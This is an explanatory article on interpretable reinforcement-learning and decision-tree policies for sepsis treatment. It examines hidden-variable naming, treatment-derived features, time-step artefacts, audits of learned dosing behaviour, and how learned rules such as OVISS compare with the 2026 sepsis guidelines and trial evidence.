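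At each step, a doctor can see which measurements would change the predicted action for the patient. But the summary of the patient's history has no units or clinical meaning, so the doctor cannot tell which past event altered the tree. The splits are also simplified for display. In the model, each split weighs all inputs and gives a probability of going left or right. To make the splits readable, Pace and colleagues keep only the input with the largest weight in each one.

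The learned memory did not work as well for dosing. The recurrent tree in the table above is the same method, and in sepsis it scored slightly below an ordinary tree with no history. Antibiotic prescription is a yes-or-no decision, while the sepsis task has 25 actions, which may explain part of the difference. For sepsis, at least, an ordinary tree given the previous action and a few totals worked much better and was easier to read.

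Recent sepsis systems often use summaries that are even harder to interpret. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) compresses all past measurements and treatments with a recurrent network trained to reproduce the current measurements and predict the next ones. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) also uses the pattern of missing measurements. Its summary predicts death after the first 72 hours with an area under the curve of 0.886, but a doctor cannot see what information the summary contains.

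### Hidden variables with physiological names

Nanayakkara and colleagues give the hidden variables a physiological meaning. Neural networks estimate stroke volume, resistance and compliance from the patient's history, and fixed equations convert these estimates back into blood pressure and heart rate. Training reduces the difference between the calculated and recorded values. They randomly blanked some of the inputs during training so that the networks had to use earlier hours instead of copying the current reading. The mean squared error per time step was 6 with complete inputs, 59 with a quarter of the inputs blanked and 258 with half blanked.

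Nanayakkara and colleagues used sepsis records from MIMIC-III, with hourly decisions and nine possible actions. The estimates were part of the 41-number state given to a set of Q-networks, and were among the inputs that most affected the networks' scores. A doctor can read the equations and the estimated resistance, but cannot see how the networks arrived at the estimate or chose the dose. The researchers write that they have not fully examined how the estimated states relate to the recommended treatments, and they do not claim that their policy would improve outcomes.

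Reconstructing blood pressure accurately is weak evidence that the estimated resistance is correct. In the table of two patients, one has twice the resistance and half the stroke volume and compliance of the other, yet every output of the equations is the same. The networks could assign one patient's hidden values to the other and still reproduce both patients' readings perfectly. Nanayakkara and colleagues acknowledge that the equations do not determine all the hidden variables. They reduce the problem by estimating only deviations from fixed baselines, but those baselines are assumed rather than measured in the patient.

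The equations do determine some combinations, such as stroke volume times resistance. The Q-networks recommended vasopressors more often as this product fell, which makes physiological sense. But by the equation for MAP, the product equals 60 × MAP / F, which a doctor could calculate from the monitor. A low product also can't be used to tell low volume from relaxed vessels, since either could cause it.

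### Testing whether the name is right

If a tree split on "low vascular tone", a doctor would probably assume that the patient's vessels had relaxed. A wrong name could be more dangerous than no name, because it would give the recommendation a convincing but false reason.

To justify the name, researchers would need to compare the variable with an independent measurement in patients whose records they had not used for training. Doctors can measure the heart's output by dilution, for example by injecting cold fluid and tracking the temperature downstream. Resistance is then the difference between arterial and venous pressure, divided by the output. With a venous pressure of 5 mmHg, the two patients in the table would have resistances of 55/8 ≈ 7 and 55/4 ≈ 14 mmHg·min/L, so doctors could easily tell them apart with this measurement.

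A variable that represents vascular resistance should correlate with it among patients with similar mean arterial pressure (MAP), because a variable that merely followed MAP would probably correlate with resistance across all patients. The variable representing resistance should also rise when a vasopressor constricts the vessels, and should not fall when a patient's pressure drops from bleeding. These results should hold in another hospital and after the model is retrained from a different random start.

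More detailed signals may make the hidden variables easier to estimate. In *iCVS*, Ravid Tannenbaum, Gottesman and colleagues (2023) use continuous arterial and venous pressure waveforms, recorded 125 times a second, instead of hourly readings. Their model has separate parameters for volume loss and vessel relaxation. They tested it on 10 critically ill children and describe the results as initial indications that it can identify bleeding, relaxed vessels and a weak heart. They also warn that several sets of hidden values often fit the same measurements.

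Researchers also name groups of patients in this way. *Cardiovascular and Autonomic Phenotypes Reveal Distinct Mechanisms of Sepsis Decompensation* (Choudhary, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorted 2,174 sepsis episodes into four groups using five-minute recordings of the heart, pulse and breathing. One group's name includes "Peripheral Vascular Dysfunction", largely because of the shape of its pulse signal. Its mortality was 28.8%, compared with 19.0% in the lowest-risk group. A classifier could assign episodes to the four groups with 90% accuracy. These results suggest that the groups are recognisable and differ in risk, but neither result is a measurement of the blood vessels.

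Researchers rarely report thorough checks of "digital twins", or continually updated models of individual people. *ICare-DT* (2026), which presents a model that updates a learned patient state every hour, cites a review of 149 digital-twin studies. Only two mentioned verification, validation and uncertainty quantification.

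## Splits that reflect charting and earlier treatment

Variable names can mislead, because a column labelled "lactate" or "SOFA" reflects the treatments staff gave, what they measured and what worried them, as well as the patient's condition. Some inputs, such as the last fluid dose, are explicitly treatment-derived, meaning they record or depend on earlier treatment. A policy can predict doctors' choices well from such inputs while using very little information about the patient's condition.

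In an invented set of 1,000 four-hour steps, norepinephrine was already running at the start of 300 of them. Doctors continued it in 270 of these and stopped it in 30. In the other 700 steps, they started it 60 times and left it off 640 times. The rule "do the same as last time" matches the doctors in 270 + 640 = 910 steps, or 91%, without using any patient measurements. It misses all 90 decisions to start or stop the drug, which are probably the ones a doctor would want advice on.

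The rule is even worse as a policy, because the policy itself then sets the last dose. A patient who is on norepinephrine never comes off it, although doctors in the example stopped it in one step out of ten.

In real sepsis records, earlier treatment strongly predicts later treatment, which is why including the previous action improved the predictions of Matsson and colleagues' trees so much. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* shows that such an input can also affect a tree's shape. In its rheumatoid arthritis tree, the previous drug dominated one side, and many of the same rules were repeated under each drug.

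### Scores, tests and filled gaps

SOFA also reflects treatment, though less obviously. The cardiovascular part of the Sepsis-3 version gives 0 points for a MAP of 70 or above without vasoactive drugs, 3 for norepinephrine at up to 0.1 µg/kg/min and 4 for a higher dose. Two patients with a MAP of 72 therefore differ by three points if one is on low-dose norepinephrine and the other is on no vasoactive drugs. Raising the dose from 0.08 to 0.12 adds another point even if the patient is otherwise unchanged. A tree that recommends norepinephrine when SOFA is high may seem to base this on organ failure when it is mostly identifying patients who are already on the drug.

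The same points can distort a reward. In Raghu and colleagues' formula, a one-point fall in SOFA adds about 0.125. Stopping a low dose of norepinephrine would immediately add about 0.38 to the reward if MAP stayed at 70 or above.

Consciousness scores can also reflect treatment and charting practice. The Glasgow Coma Scale (GCS) runs from 3 to 15 and rates eye opening, speech and movement. Sedatives suppress all three and a breathing tube prevents speech, so a deeply sedated patient with a healthy brain can score 3. If staff instead record the score they would expect without sedation, the same patient scores 15. The inputs to the network in *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* include GCS and SOFA but not sedatives, so they don't directly distinguish a sedated patient from one whose brain is failing. The GCS also contributes up to four points to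 the SOFA score, so the SOFA total has the same ambiguity.

Doctors choose when to order laboratory tests. They tend to repeat a lactate measurement when a patient worries them, so the existence of a result carries information whatever its value. Some researchers use this signal deliberately, as in the model described earlier that takes the pattern of missing measurements as an input, but a tree can also pick it up by accident. Suppose researchers fill in every missing lactate as 1.7, and the tree splits at 1.65 and again at 1.75. The patients between the two thresholds are mostly those whose doctors saw no need for the test, so the splits separate unmeasured patients from measured ones, even though they look like a fine physiological distinction.

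Once missing values are filled in, they are hard to tell from measured ones. The sepsis data in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, prepared with the AI Clinician's code, include a starting lactate for every patient. Doctors are unlikely to have measured lactate in all of them at that point, so some of these values are probably estimates.

Carrying old measurements forward causes a different error. A lactate of 4.2 from midnight may still be in the table at 8 a.m., when the patient has recovered, and a tree that splits on lactate at 2 would respond to the old value. If doctors skipped the repeat test because the patient looked better, the error mainly affects recovering patients. All these problems come from how the variables are defined and collected, and each tree has to be checked to see how often they change its recommendations.

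### A fall in pressure within one step

Dividing a stay into four-hour steps can hide the reason for a treatment. In an invented case, one patient's MAP averaged 76 from 04:00 to 08:00 without drugs.

| Time | MAP (mmHg) | Norepinephrine (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 76 | none |
| 09:00 | 52 | 0.10 from 09:15 |
| 10:00 | 78 | 0.10 |
| 11:00 | 78 | 0.10 |
| Whole step | 71 (average) | 0.10 (highest) |

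A patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP) falls to 52, and a doctor restores it with norepinephrine, a vasopressor. If researchers pair the average MAP over a time step with the treatment given in that same step, the record shows "MAP 71, norepinephrine 0.10". It omits the 52 that prompted the drug, so a tree would learn that doctors treat patients whose pressure is normal. The average also includes the drug's effect, which the doctor could not have known when deciding.

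Pairing the treatment with the previous step's measurements avoids using later information but creates another false sequence of events. The patient's MAP now appears to fall from 76 to 71 after norepinephrine, as if the drug had lowered it.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris measured this reversal for insulin in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients, they looked for high glucose followed by more insulin and low glucose followed by less. The insulin change came a median of 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. When they divided the records into fixed intervals and paired each treatment with the preceding interval's measurements, the apparent order of cause and effect reversed in over 70% of the pairs, and longer intervals made the problem worse.

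Vasopressors could easily produce the same error because they take effect within half an hour, as Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) point out in *Trajectory Inspection*. They replicated the AI Clinician, which records the highest vasopressor dose in each step, so a brief infusion at the start of a step looks the same as a four-hour one. A patient who came off the drug and left the unit within the same step therefore appears to have left while still on it. In the training records, 4.9% of stays that ended in discharge and survival ended on a vasopressor. In simulations of the learned policy, 52.8% did. Ji and colleagues consider this clinically implausible, since doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug before discharge. They suggest that the four-hour steps contributed, as did treating the end of the data window as a discharge.

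One remedy is to end the interval at the moment of treatment. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* uses one-hour intervals and moves any measurement taken after a treatment into the next interval. In the example, the interval before the drug would run from 08:15 to 09:15 and contain only the MAP of 52 that the doctor acted on.

### Experiments with shorter steps

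Frost, Vaidya and Harris also tested the consequences in a diabetes simulator, where they could run each policy and measure its results. Their simulated clinician adjusted insulin at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. They trained three learning algorithms on its records, either with the original timings or after dividing the records into equal steps. With the original timings, both reinforcement-learning algorithms did better than the simulated clinician. With four-hour steps, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than with the original timings. Yet value estimates from the averaged records predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

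Very short steps did not solve the problem either. Dividing the records into 10-minute steps split one two-hour infusion into twelve separate decisions, and only one algorithm improved on the clinician, by a modest amount. The four-hour test was also harsh, because no simulated decision lasted more than two hours. The simulator timed decisions without regard to the patient's condition, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates.

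For sepsis, the only evidence comes from records. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang trained policies with time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 stays. They tested each policy on records divided into each of the four step sizes and scored it by estimated survival, which was 94.1% for the doctors. The table gives results for policies trained with a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour.

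| Step used in training | Value on one-hour records | Value on four-hour records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 94.9 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 94.9 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 94.4 |

Sun and Tang conclude that one- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall. They discount the 97.6 estimate because, after weighting, it is based on the equivalent of only 26 patients. The other one-hour estimates are based on fewer than 50 each, and their confidence intervals overlap. When training used a neural network to estimate the doctors' behaviour, no step size was consistently best. The experiment gives a reason to question the four-hour convention, but it does not show that shorter steps removed the false pairings.

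*Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses much longer time steps of 24 hours for steroid dosing and warns that they may miss rapid deterioration and increases in vasopressor dose.

### An optimal policy that depends on the last fluid dose

A policy can score perfectly in a simulation and still depend heavily on earlier treatment. Gross found an example in ICU-Sepsis, the public model built from the AI Clinician's data preparation. Because the model is small, a computer can calculate the exact range of survival rates, from 0.633 under the worst possible policy to 0.875 under the best. Under any policy, at least 44% of simulated patients pass through a state in the top quarter of SOFA scores, so some harm is unavoidable in the model.

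Gross then trained a neural network to copy the computed optimal policy, using the 47 average measurements of each state as input. Gross trained it further with reinforcement learning, while a safeguard replaced any suboptimal action with an optimal one. The finished network's survival rate was 0.875, the best possible. It gave 54% of simulated patients the highest fluid level without a vasopressor at some point, while 22% survived without ever receiving fluids or a vasopressor.

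Gross disconnected the network's inputs one at a time and recalculated survival to find out which inputs mattered. Survival dropped most when the disconnected input was the fluid dose given in the previous four hours. Gross also shuffled each input's values between states and measured how the network's choices changed. The previous fluid dose was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's changing condition.

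The rankings do not establish this, though the warning is reasonable. The network learned from the model's optimal policy rather than from doctors, so it did not simply pick up their habit of repeating doses. Each state in ICU-Sepsis has one fixed set of 47 numbers, and the network may use the previous fluid dose only to tell states apart. An input with a wide numerical range can also dominate a network if nobody rescales it. A ranking also does not show whether a high previous dose leads to more fluid or less.

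The dependence could still be dangerous outside the model. In ICU-Sepsis, a given state's fluid dose always comes with the same blood pressure, lactate and other values, so the survival rate does not measure how the network would act if that dose came with different values. In a real patient, the same previous dose may accompany a very different condition.

### Less treatment as lactate rises

A model can also score better while responding worse to the patient. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao compare two transformers, neural networks that process sequences. MedDT receives the patient's past doses and learns to reproduce the doctors' next dose. HCT-RL does not receive past doses and learns from both imitation and estimates of future reward.

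| | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in copying doctors | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Estimated value | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| Sensitivity to noise in creatinine | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Treatment as lactate rises | falls by about 15%, then partly recovers | rises by about 10% |
| Extra vasopressor response when heart rate and lactate also worsen | almost none | clear |

MedDT is the better model by the usual measures, which are in the top two rows. The other rows come from three audits, in which Ren and Liao changed selected measurements and recorded how the recommended doses changed.

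The creatinine audit adds random noise to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and to nothing else. Ren and Liao expect a sound policy's doses to change little in response. MedDT's doses changed about twice as much as HCT-RL's, but this is weak evidence of a fault because a doctor might sensibly give less fluid to a patient whose kidneys are failing.

For the lactate audit, Ren and Liao set every patient's lactate to each of 15 levels in turn and held it constant over the 24-hour window. They chose this test because guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation, and rising lactate should not normally lead to less support. MedDT reduced treatment as lactate rose over much of the range. The audit combines fluids and vasopressors into one number, so it does not show which one fell, although the paper's abstract refers to vasopressors.

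In the blood-pressure audit, MAP falls alone in one scenario and together with rising heart rate and lactate in the other. The combined scenario is more dangerous, and HCT-RL raised its vasopressor dose more steeply there. MedDT responded almost the same way in both scenarios. On MIMIC-IV, a newer set of records from the same hospital, MedDT gave less vasopressor in the combined scenario. The lactate and blood-pressure results come from a single training run of each model, so they may vary with the random start.

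Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's behaviour to withdrawal of care. When doctors switch a dying patient to comfort care, they stop vasopressors while lactate is high, and a model that copies them may learn that high lactate calls for less treatment. A review they cite found that withdrawal preceded between 0% and 84% of intensive-care deaths, depending on the study.

But the researchers did not test their explanation. The records did not label goals of care, so they could not separate withdrawal of treatment from other dose reductions. They also followed the AI Clinician's data preparation, which already excludes many patients whose doctors seem to have withdrawn treatment. If they kept that exclusion, some of the clearest cases were missing from the training data. Lactate can also stay high for hours after blood pressure has recovered, when doctors are already reducing the vasopressor for a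 good reason. MedDT and HCT-RL differ in their training as well as their inputs, so comparing them does not show that removing past doses fixed the problem.

### Why a policy needs the dosing history

The inputs should keep some record of earlier treatment, because the same measurements can call for different doses depending on what the patient has already received. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* argues that leaving out past treatment assumes it can affect the future only through the measurements in the state. This assumption is usually false, because vasopressors can have serious long-term effects on the heart and vessels that do not appear in those measurements.

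The value of a split on earlier treatment depends on how the policy uses it. A tree might split on whether norepinephrine is running and then use MAP and its trend to decide whether to lower the dose, which is close to how a doctor would reason. A tree that makes the same split and then simply continues the drug is using the treatment history as a substitute for assessing the patient's current condition. The previous dose would rank as the most important input in both trees, so a ranking like Gross's cannot distinguish them.

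### Checking a suspicious split

The following invented tree has a fault like MedDT's.

```
Was norepinephrine running in the last step?
├── yes: Is lactate above 4 mmol/L?
│        ├── yes: stop norepinephrine
│        └── no:  continue norepinephrine
└── no:  no norepinephrine
```

A doctor can find the fault by reading the direction of the lactate split, whereas Ren and Liao needed an audit to find it in a transformer. The tree also never starts norepinephrine. Reading a tree can also expose a poorly chosen reward, as it did with the ventilator tree that split first on SpO2. But the direction of the lactate split does not explain why it arose. Withdrawal of care, slow lactate clearance or chance could each produce it. Even a split in a sensible direction can be misleading, since one that gives more vasopressor at high SOFA scores may only be detecting patients who already receive it.

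Researchers can also remove a feature and refit the tree. If the new tree performs just as well without lactate, the feature was not necessary for that performance. The result is harder to interpret when other inputs carry the same information. Without the last norepinephrine dose, for example, the tree could split on SOFA and regain much of the lost performance, so researchers should also try removing all treatment-derived features together. If performance then drops, the features carried useful information, but the drop does not show whether the tree was using it legitimately. Disconnecting an input from a finished network, as Gross did, shows only how much that network depends on the input, not whether a network retrained without it could perform as well.

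Varying one feature at a time is easy in a tree because the recommendation can change only at a threshold. Raising lactate from 3 to 5 changes "continue" to "stop" for patients on norepinephrine and changes nothing for the others. The test shows how the policy responds, not how a patient would. It can also create impossible patients. For example, adding norepinephrine at 0.12 to a patient's record without changing SOFA leaves a score that contradicts the dose. Ren and Liao acknowledge that their audits assume measurements can change independently. Changing related values together, as in their blood-pressure audit, makes the test patients more realistic, but researchers must then decide how far heart rate and lactate should rise for a given fall in pressure.

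## Comparing learned rules with sepsis guidelines

Ren and Liao took the standard for their lactate audit from treatment guidelines, and a doctor would probably check an unfamiliar decision tree against guidelines too. The current edition is the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline by Prescott and colleagues, which updates the 2021 edition. It rates the strength of each recommendation and the certainty of its evidence. A strong recommendation should apply to nearly all patients in the situation described, while a conditional one suits most of them, but doctors should weigh the circumstances. The following items, from the list published by the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), concern fluids and vasopressors.

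| Question | Recommendation | Strength | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial fluid | At least 30 mL/kg of salt solution (crystalloid) in 3 hours | Conditional | Low |
| Order of treatment | Fluid first, vasopressor if pressure stays low | Conditional | Very low |
| Fluid after 30 mL/kg | Either a liberal or a restrictive strategy | Conditional | Low |
| MAP target | 65 mmHg | Strong | Moderate |
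| MAP target from age 65 | 60–65 mmHg | Conditional | Low |
| First vasopressor | Norepinephrine rather than dopamine | Strong | High |
| Second vasopressor | Add vasopressin if the norepinephrine dose keeps rising | Conditional | Moderate |
| Lactate | Measure it; if raised, repeat it to guide treatment | Conditional | Low |

The 30 mL/kg recommendation rests on observational studies, and Prescott and colleagues know of no prospective study that compared initial volumes. They quote a 2025 European guideline that suggests "up to" 30 mL/kg, so a policy that gives 20 mL/kg follows the European guideline but not the 30 mL/kg recommendation. They also caution that conditional recommendations may not suit rigid performance measures, and the percentage of a policy's doses that comply with guidelines is such a measure.

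Learned rules can also conflict with the remarks attached to the recommendations. The remark on lactate advises against continuing fluid until lactate is normal. The invented three-leaf tree from the first section goes against this advice, because it gives another 500 mL every four hours as long as lactate stays above 2.

### Lining up a tree with the guideline

Writing the guideline as a tree shows what a learned tree would need in order to follow it. This simplified version leaves out, for example, patients so unstable that they may need a vasopressor immediately.

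```
Is MAP below 65 or lactate above 2?
├── no:  the initial-fluid recommendation does not apply
└── yes: Has the patient received 30 mL/kg of fluid?
         ├── no:  give the rest within 3 hours of starting
         └── yes: Is MAP below the target for the patient's age?
                  ├── yes: start or raise norepinephrine
                  └── no:  do not raise norepinephrine; judge further fluid case by case
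```

The 2026 guideline uses the patient's weight, age and total fluid since treatment began. It sets a target for mean arterial pressure (MAP) but gives no norepinephrine dose, so a researcher cannot judge a learned dose of 0.10 µg/kg/min right or wrong from the guideline alone. The researcher can check only whether the dose rises when MAP is below the target and falls when MAP is well above it. The target depends on age. For a 72-year-old with a MAP of 62 mmHg, the three-leaf tree recommends norepinephrine because 62 is below 65, although the guideline accepts that pressure.

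A fair comparison needs the same patients, time window, units and permitted actions. For initial fluid, the guideline and the AI Clinician differ in all four.

| | Guideline | AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Septic shock or signs of poor blood flow | All included patients with sepsis |
| Time window | First 3 hours of treatment | Up to 18 four-hour steps around onset |
| Unit | mL per kg | mL |
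| Permitted actions | Any volume | Five levels, the highest above 530 mL |

For an 80 kg patient of average height, 30 mL/kg is 2,400 mL. The AI Clinician places that volume in its open-ended top level, where it recommends the same median volume for every patient. The guideline volume is 1,500 mL for a 50 kg person and 3,000 mL for a tall 100 kg person, so no single volume can match both. The algorithm also could not learn whether 2,400 mL works better than 800 mL, because it scored them together. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* starts its top level at 960 mL, so it has the same problem. Levels in mL/kg with a boundary at 30 would allow the comparison if the records included enough cases on each side.

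Another problem is that patient records may omit fluid given before intensive care. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* that MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same hospital as the AI Clinician's training data, covers only intensive care. If the 80 kg patient received 2,000 mL in the emergency department and 500 mL in the first four hours of intensive care, the total of 31 mL/kg follows the guideline, but a record that starts in intensive care shows only 6 mL/kg. If the patient survives, a learning algorithm attributes the survival to the 500 mL. Such patients are probably common, since Prescott and colleagues cite three large trials in which patients had received about 30 mL/kg on average before they enrolled.

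The AI Clinician's preference for less fluid than doctors gave mostly concerns treatment after the first three hours, which make up at most two of its 18 steps. The records may also miss some of the fluid given in those hours. After the initial 30 mL/kg, the guideline allows both liberal and restrictive strategies, so the AI Clinician's best-known departure from practice may be consistent with the guideline.

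### Policies that disagree with each other

Other policies learned from the same hospital's records differ from practice in other ways. In septic shock, the policy in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* chose the highest fluid level more often than doctors did, and the highest vasopressor doses less often. Raghu and colleagues found that their policy used vasopressors about as sparingly as doctors did, except in the sickest patients. The AI Clinician used them nearly twice as often as doctors did. The three policies therefore give no consistent guidance on vasopressors, though the comparisons cover somewhat different groups of patients.

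*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* found that, in its model, giving every patient no vasopressor and the lowest fluid level had about the same estimated value as the doctors' treatment. This result is a reason for caution about treating learned rules' departures from the guidelines as discoveries. The paper warns that estimates can be biased against treatment when a state mixes sicker, heavily treated patients with healthier ones. The researchers reduced this bias by grouping patients differently, but some mixing remained. Their method still rejected 69.9% of the doctors' decisions as inferior, with 99% confidence. That confidence reflects only how much the estimates varied between random samples of the records, so a bias present in every sample would not lower it.

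### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

The Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock study (OVISS), by Kalimouttou and colleagues, examines only when to start vasopressin, a hormone that constricts blood vessels by a different route from norepinephrine. The guideline suggests adding it when the norepinephrine dose keeps rising, but gives no threshold. The AI Clinician cannot recommend when to start vasopressin because it converts all vasopressors into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine.

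Kalimouttou and colleagues trained their policy on 3,608 patients in septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine at five Californian hospitals. The records covered up to 120 hours in one-hour steps, and at each step the policy could start vasopressin or not. They then tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The table compares the doctors with the learned rule in the larger test group; every row except the first gives the median at the time vasopressin started.

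| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The biggest difference is in the first row, and it affects all the others. The rule's medians include thousands of patients whose doctors never gave them vasopressin, many of them presumably less ill. The lower doses and scores therefore do not show how much earlier a given patient would start vasopressin under the rule. The norepinephrine dose of 0.20 is a median, not a threshold. The middle half of the doses at which the rule started vasopressin ran from 0.08 to 0.45, and the median was 0.16 in one test database and 0.35 in another. A doctor who began vasopressin whenever norepinephrine reached 0.20 would be following a much simpler rule than the one in the study.

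The researchers estimated that the total reward would be 31 points higher under the learned rule than under the doctors' treatment (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, hours in which the doctor's action matched the rule were associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital than hours in which it did not (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). But only 338 of the 2,362 patients for whom both the rule and the doctors chose vasopressin received it in the hour the rule recommended.

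The result weakened in some of the researchers' own checks, which changed the analysis but not the patients. When they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). The results were no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weights.

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal on a website that reviews intensive-care research, also questions the reward. The reward gave 1 point for each hour survived and took away 20 for death. Ignoring the smaller rewards, a patient who recovers enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours and one who dies after 44 hours both score 24. The reward also gave points for improvements over the next few hours, including 3 for a fall in SOFA and 1 for a fall in norepinephrine. Starting vasopressin can earn both without the patient improving,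 because SOFA counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. If it lets a doctor lower norepinephrine from 0.12 to 0.08, the policy gains 4 points, a fifth of the penalty for a death. This could have pushed the rule towards starting vasopressin in nearly everyone, although it would not by itself explain why mortality was lower when doctors' actions matched the rule.

The Bottom Line adds that the training method did not penalise actions that doctors had never taken in a given state. The policy also lacked information that doctors use at the bedside, such as heart ultrasound and the response to fluid. The appraisal still supports testing a policy of this kind in practice, with a person checking its decisions.

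Kalimouttou and colleagues compared their rule with three simple ones, which is relevant to anyone who would prefer a readable tree. These started vasopressin when lactate exceeded 4, when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7, or when MAP was below 65 more than 12 hours after shock began. All three were associated with worse survival than the doctors' decisions. But the last two start vasopressin very late. A norepinephrine dose of 0.7 is almost twice the doctors' median and more than three times the learned rule's. The comparison is evidence against waiting, and a short tree with earlier thresholds might have done much better.

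Reactions from clinicians were mixed. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presents the findings as a reason to start vasopressin earlier and more often. But it also quotes the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah, who says OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* discusses a different observational study and argues that the severity of shock matters more than arbitrary time limits. Prescott and colleagues compare the OVISS doses with a survey of their own panel, whose members add vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3. They call the figures similar, although 0.3 is slightly closer to the doctors' 0.37 than to the rule's 0.20.

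### Evidence from randomised trials

Trials give OVISS some support. Prescott and colleagues pooled nine trials with 1,439 patients and found that adding vasopressin probably reduces deaths compared with raising norepinephrine alone (risk ratio 0.89, interval 0.79 to 1.01). In VASST, the largest of the nine, 28-day mortality was 35.4% with vasopressin and 39.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among patients on less than 15 µg/min of norepinephrine, mortality was 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without it. For an 80 kg patient, 15 µg/min is 0.19 µg/kg/min, close to the learned rule's median. However, the evidence that the drug's effect differed between milder and more severe shock was weak, and these results don't test the learned rule's timing. Vasopressin may also increase the risk of losing blood flow to the fingers (risk ratio 2.87, interval 0.84 to 9.82).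 The OVISS reward did not count that harm, and the rule would give the drug to nearly three times as many patients.

The AI Clinician's policy of giving less fluid and more vasopressor resembles a strategy that several trials have tested. Prescott and colleagues pooled four trials, with 3,320 patients in total, that compared restrictive with liberal fluid after initial resuscitation. The risk ratio for death was 1.00 (interval 0.91 to 1.10). ARISE FLUIDS, the trial from the first section, was still under way when they wrote. It enrolled 1,000 adults at 51 hospitals, according to MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*. Patients in both the early-vasopressor group and the comparison group spent a median of 76 of the first 90 days alive and out of hospital, according to St Emlyn's' *To squeeze or not to squeeze*. Fluid on the lungs affected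 0.6% of the early-vasopressor group and 5.0% of the comparison group.

ARISE FLUIDS does not settle the 30 mL/kg question. Patients entered the trial after receiving 1,000 to 2,000 mL of fluid, according to Critical Care Reviews, and an emergency physician commenting on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal objects that the group assigned more fluid did not get 30 mL/kg. More evidence should come from EVIS, a British trial of early vasopressors. DataLookout's *Early Vasopressors in Sepsis*, which tracks the trial's registry entry, lists it as recruiting, with an enrolment target reduced from 3,286 to about 1,000.

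These results make the AI Clinician's claimed benefit harder to believe. They do not refute the policy, because it varies the dose with the patient's state, whereas the trials compared one strategy for everyone with another. Its estimated value implied a rise in survival from about 82% to 98%, which would prevent almost nine deaths in ten. Based on the pooled trials, a general shift in dosing in the same direction is unlikely to prevent more than about one death in ten on average, so nearly all the claimed benefit would have to come from choosing the right patients for each dose.

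Trials in older patients favour lower targets for mean arterial pressure (MAP). In the 65 trial, which enrolled older patients with low blood pressure caused by widened vessels, 41.0% died within 90 days when doctors accepted a MAP of 60–65, against 43.8% under usual care. Prescott and colleagues' pooled analysis of patients aged 65 or over found fewer deaths with lower targets (risk ratio 0.89, interval 0.81 to 0.98). A later trial of 518 older patients reported higher mortality with a target of 80–85 than with 65–70. The AI Clinician's extra vasopressor does not conflict with these results if it replaces fluid and MAP stays near 65. If it raises MAP to 80 in a 75-year-old, the trials suggest harm. A tree that split on MAP and age could distinguish these two cases, which an average dose cannot.

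One of the more promising recent results involves capillary refill time, which is how long colour takes to return to the skin after someone presses on it. In ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, with 1,467 patients, doctors in one group adjusted treatment to keep this time short. The researchers compared pairs of patients from the two groups, first on death, then on time on life support, then on length of stay. The capillary-refill group had the better result 1.16 times as often as the usual-care group (confidence interval 1.02 to 1.33). Many learned policies cannot use capillary refill because their data do not include it. For example, it is not among Raghu and colleagues' 48 variables, so a tree trained on those variables cannot split on it.

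### Two explanations for a disagreement

If a policy still differs from the guideline after a researcher has matched patients, timing, units and actions, the policy's treatment may be better. Guidelines do change, and a policy that left 75-year-olds at a MAP of 62 would have broken the 2021 recommendation but would now be supported by newer trials. OVISS may be a similar case. Its recommendations are broadly in line with the results of the vasopressin trials, and its association with lower mortality was consistent across the external databases.

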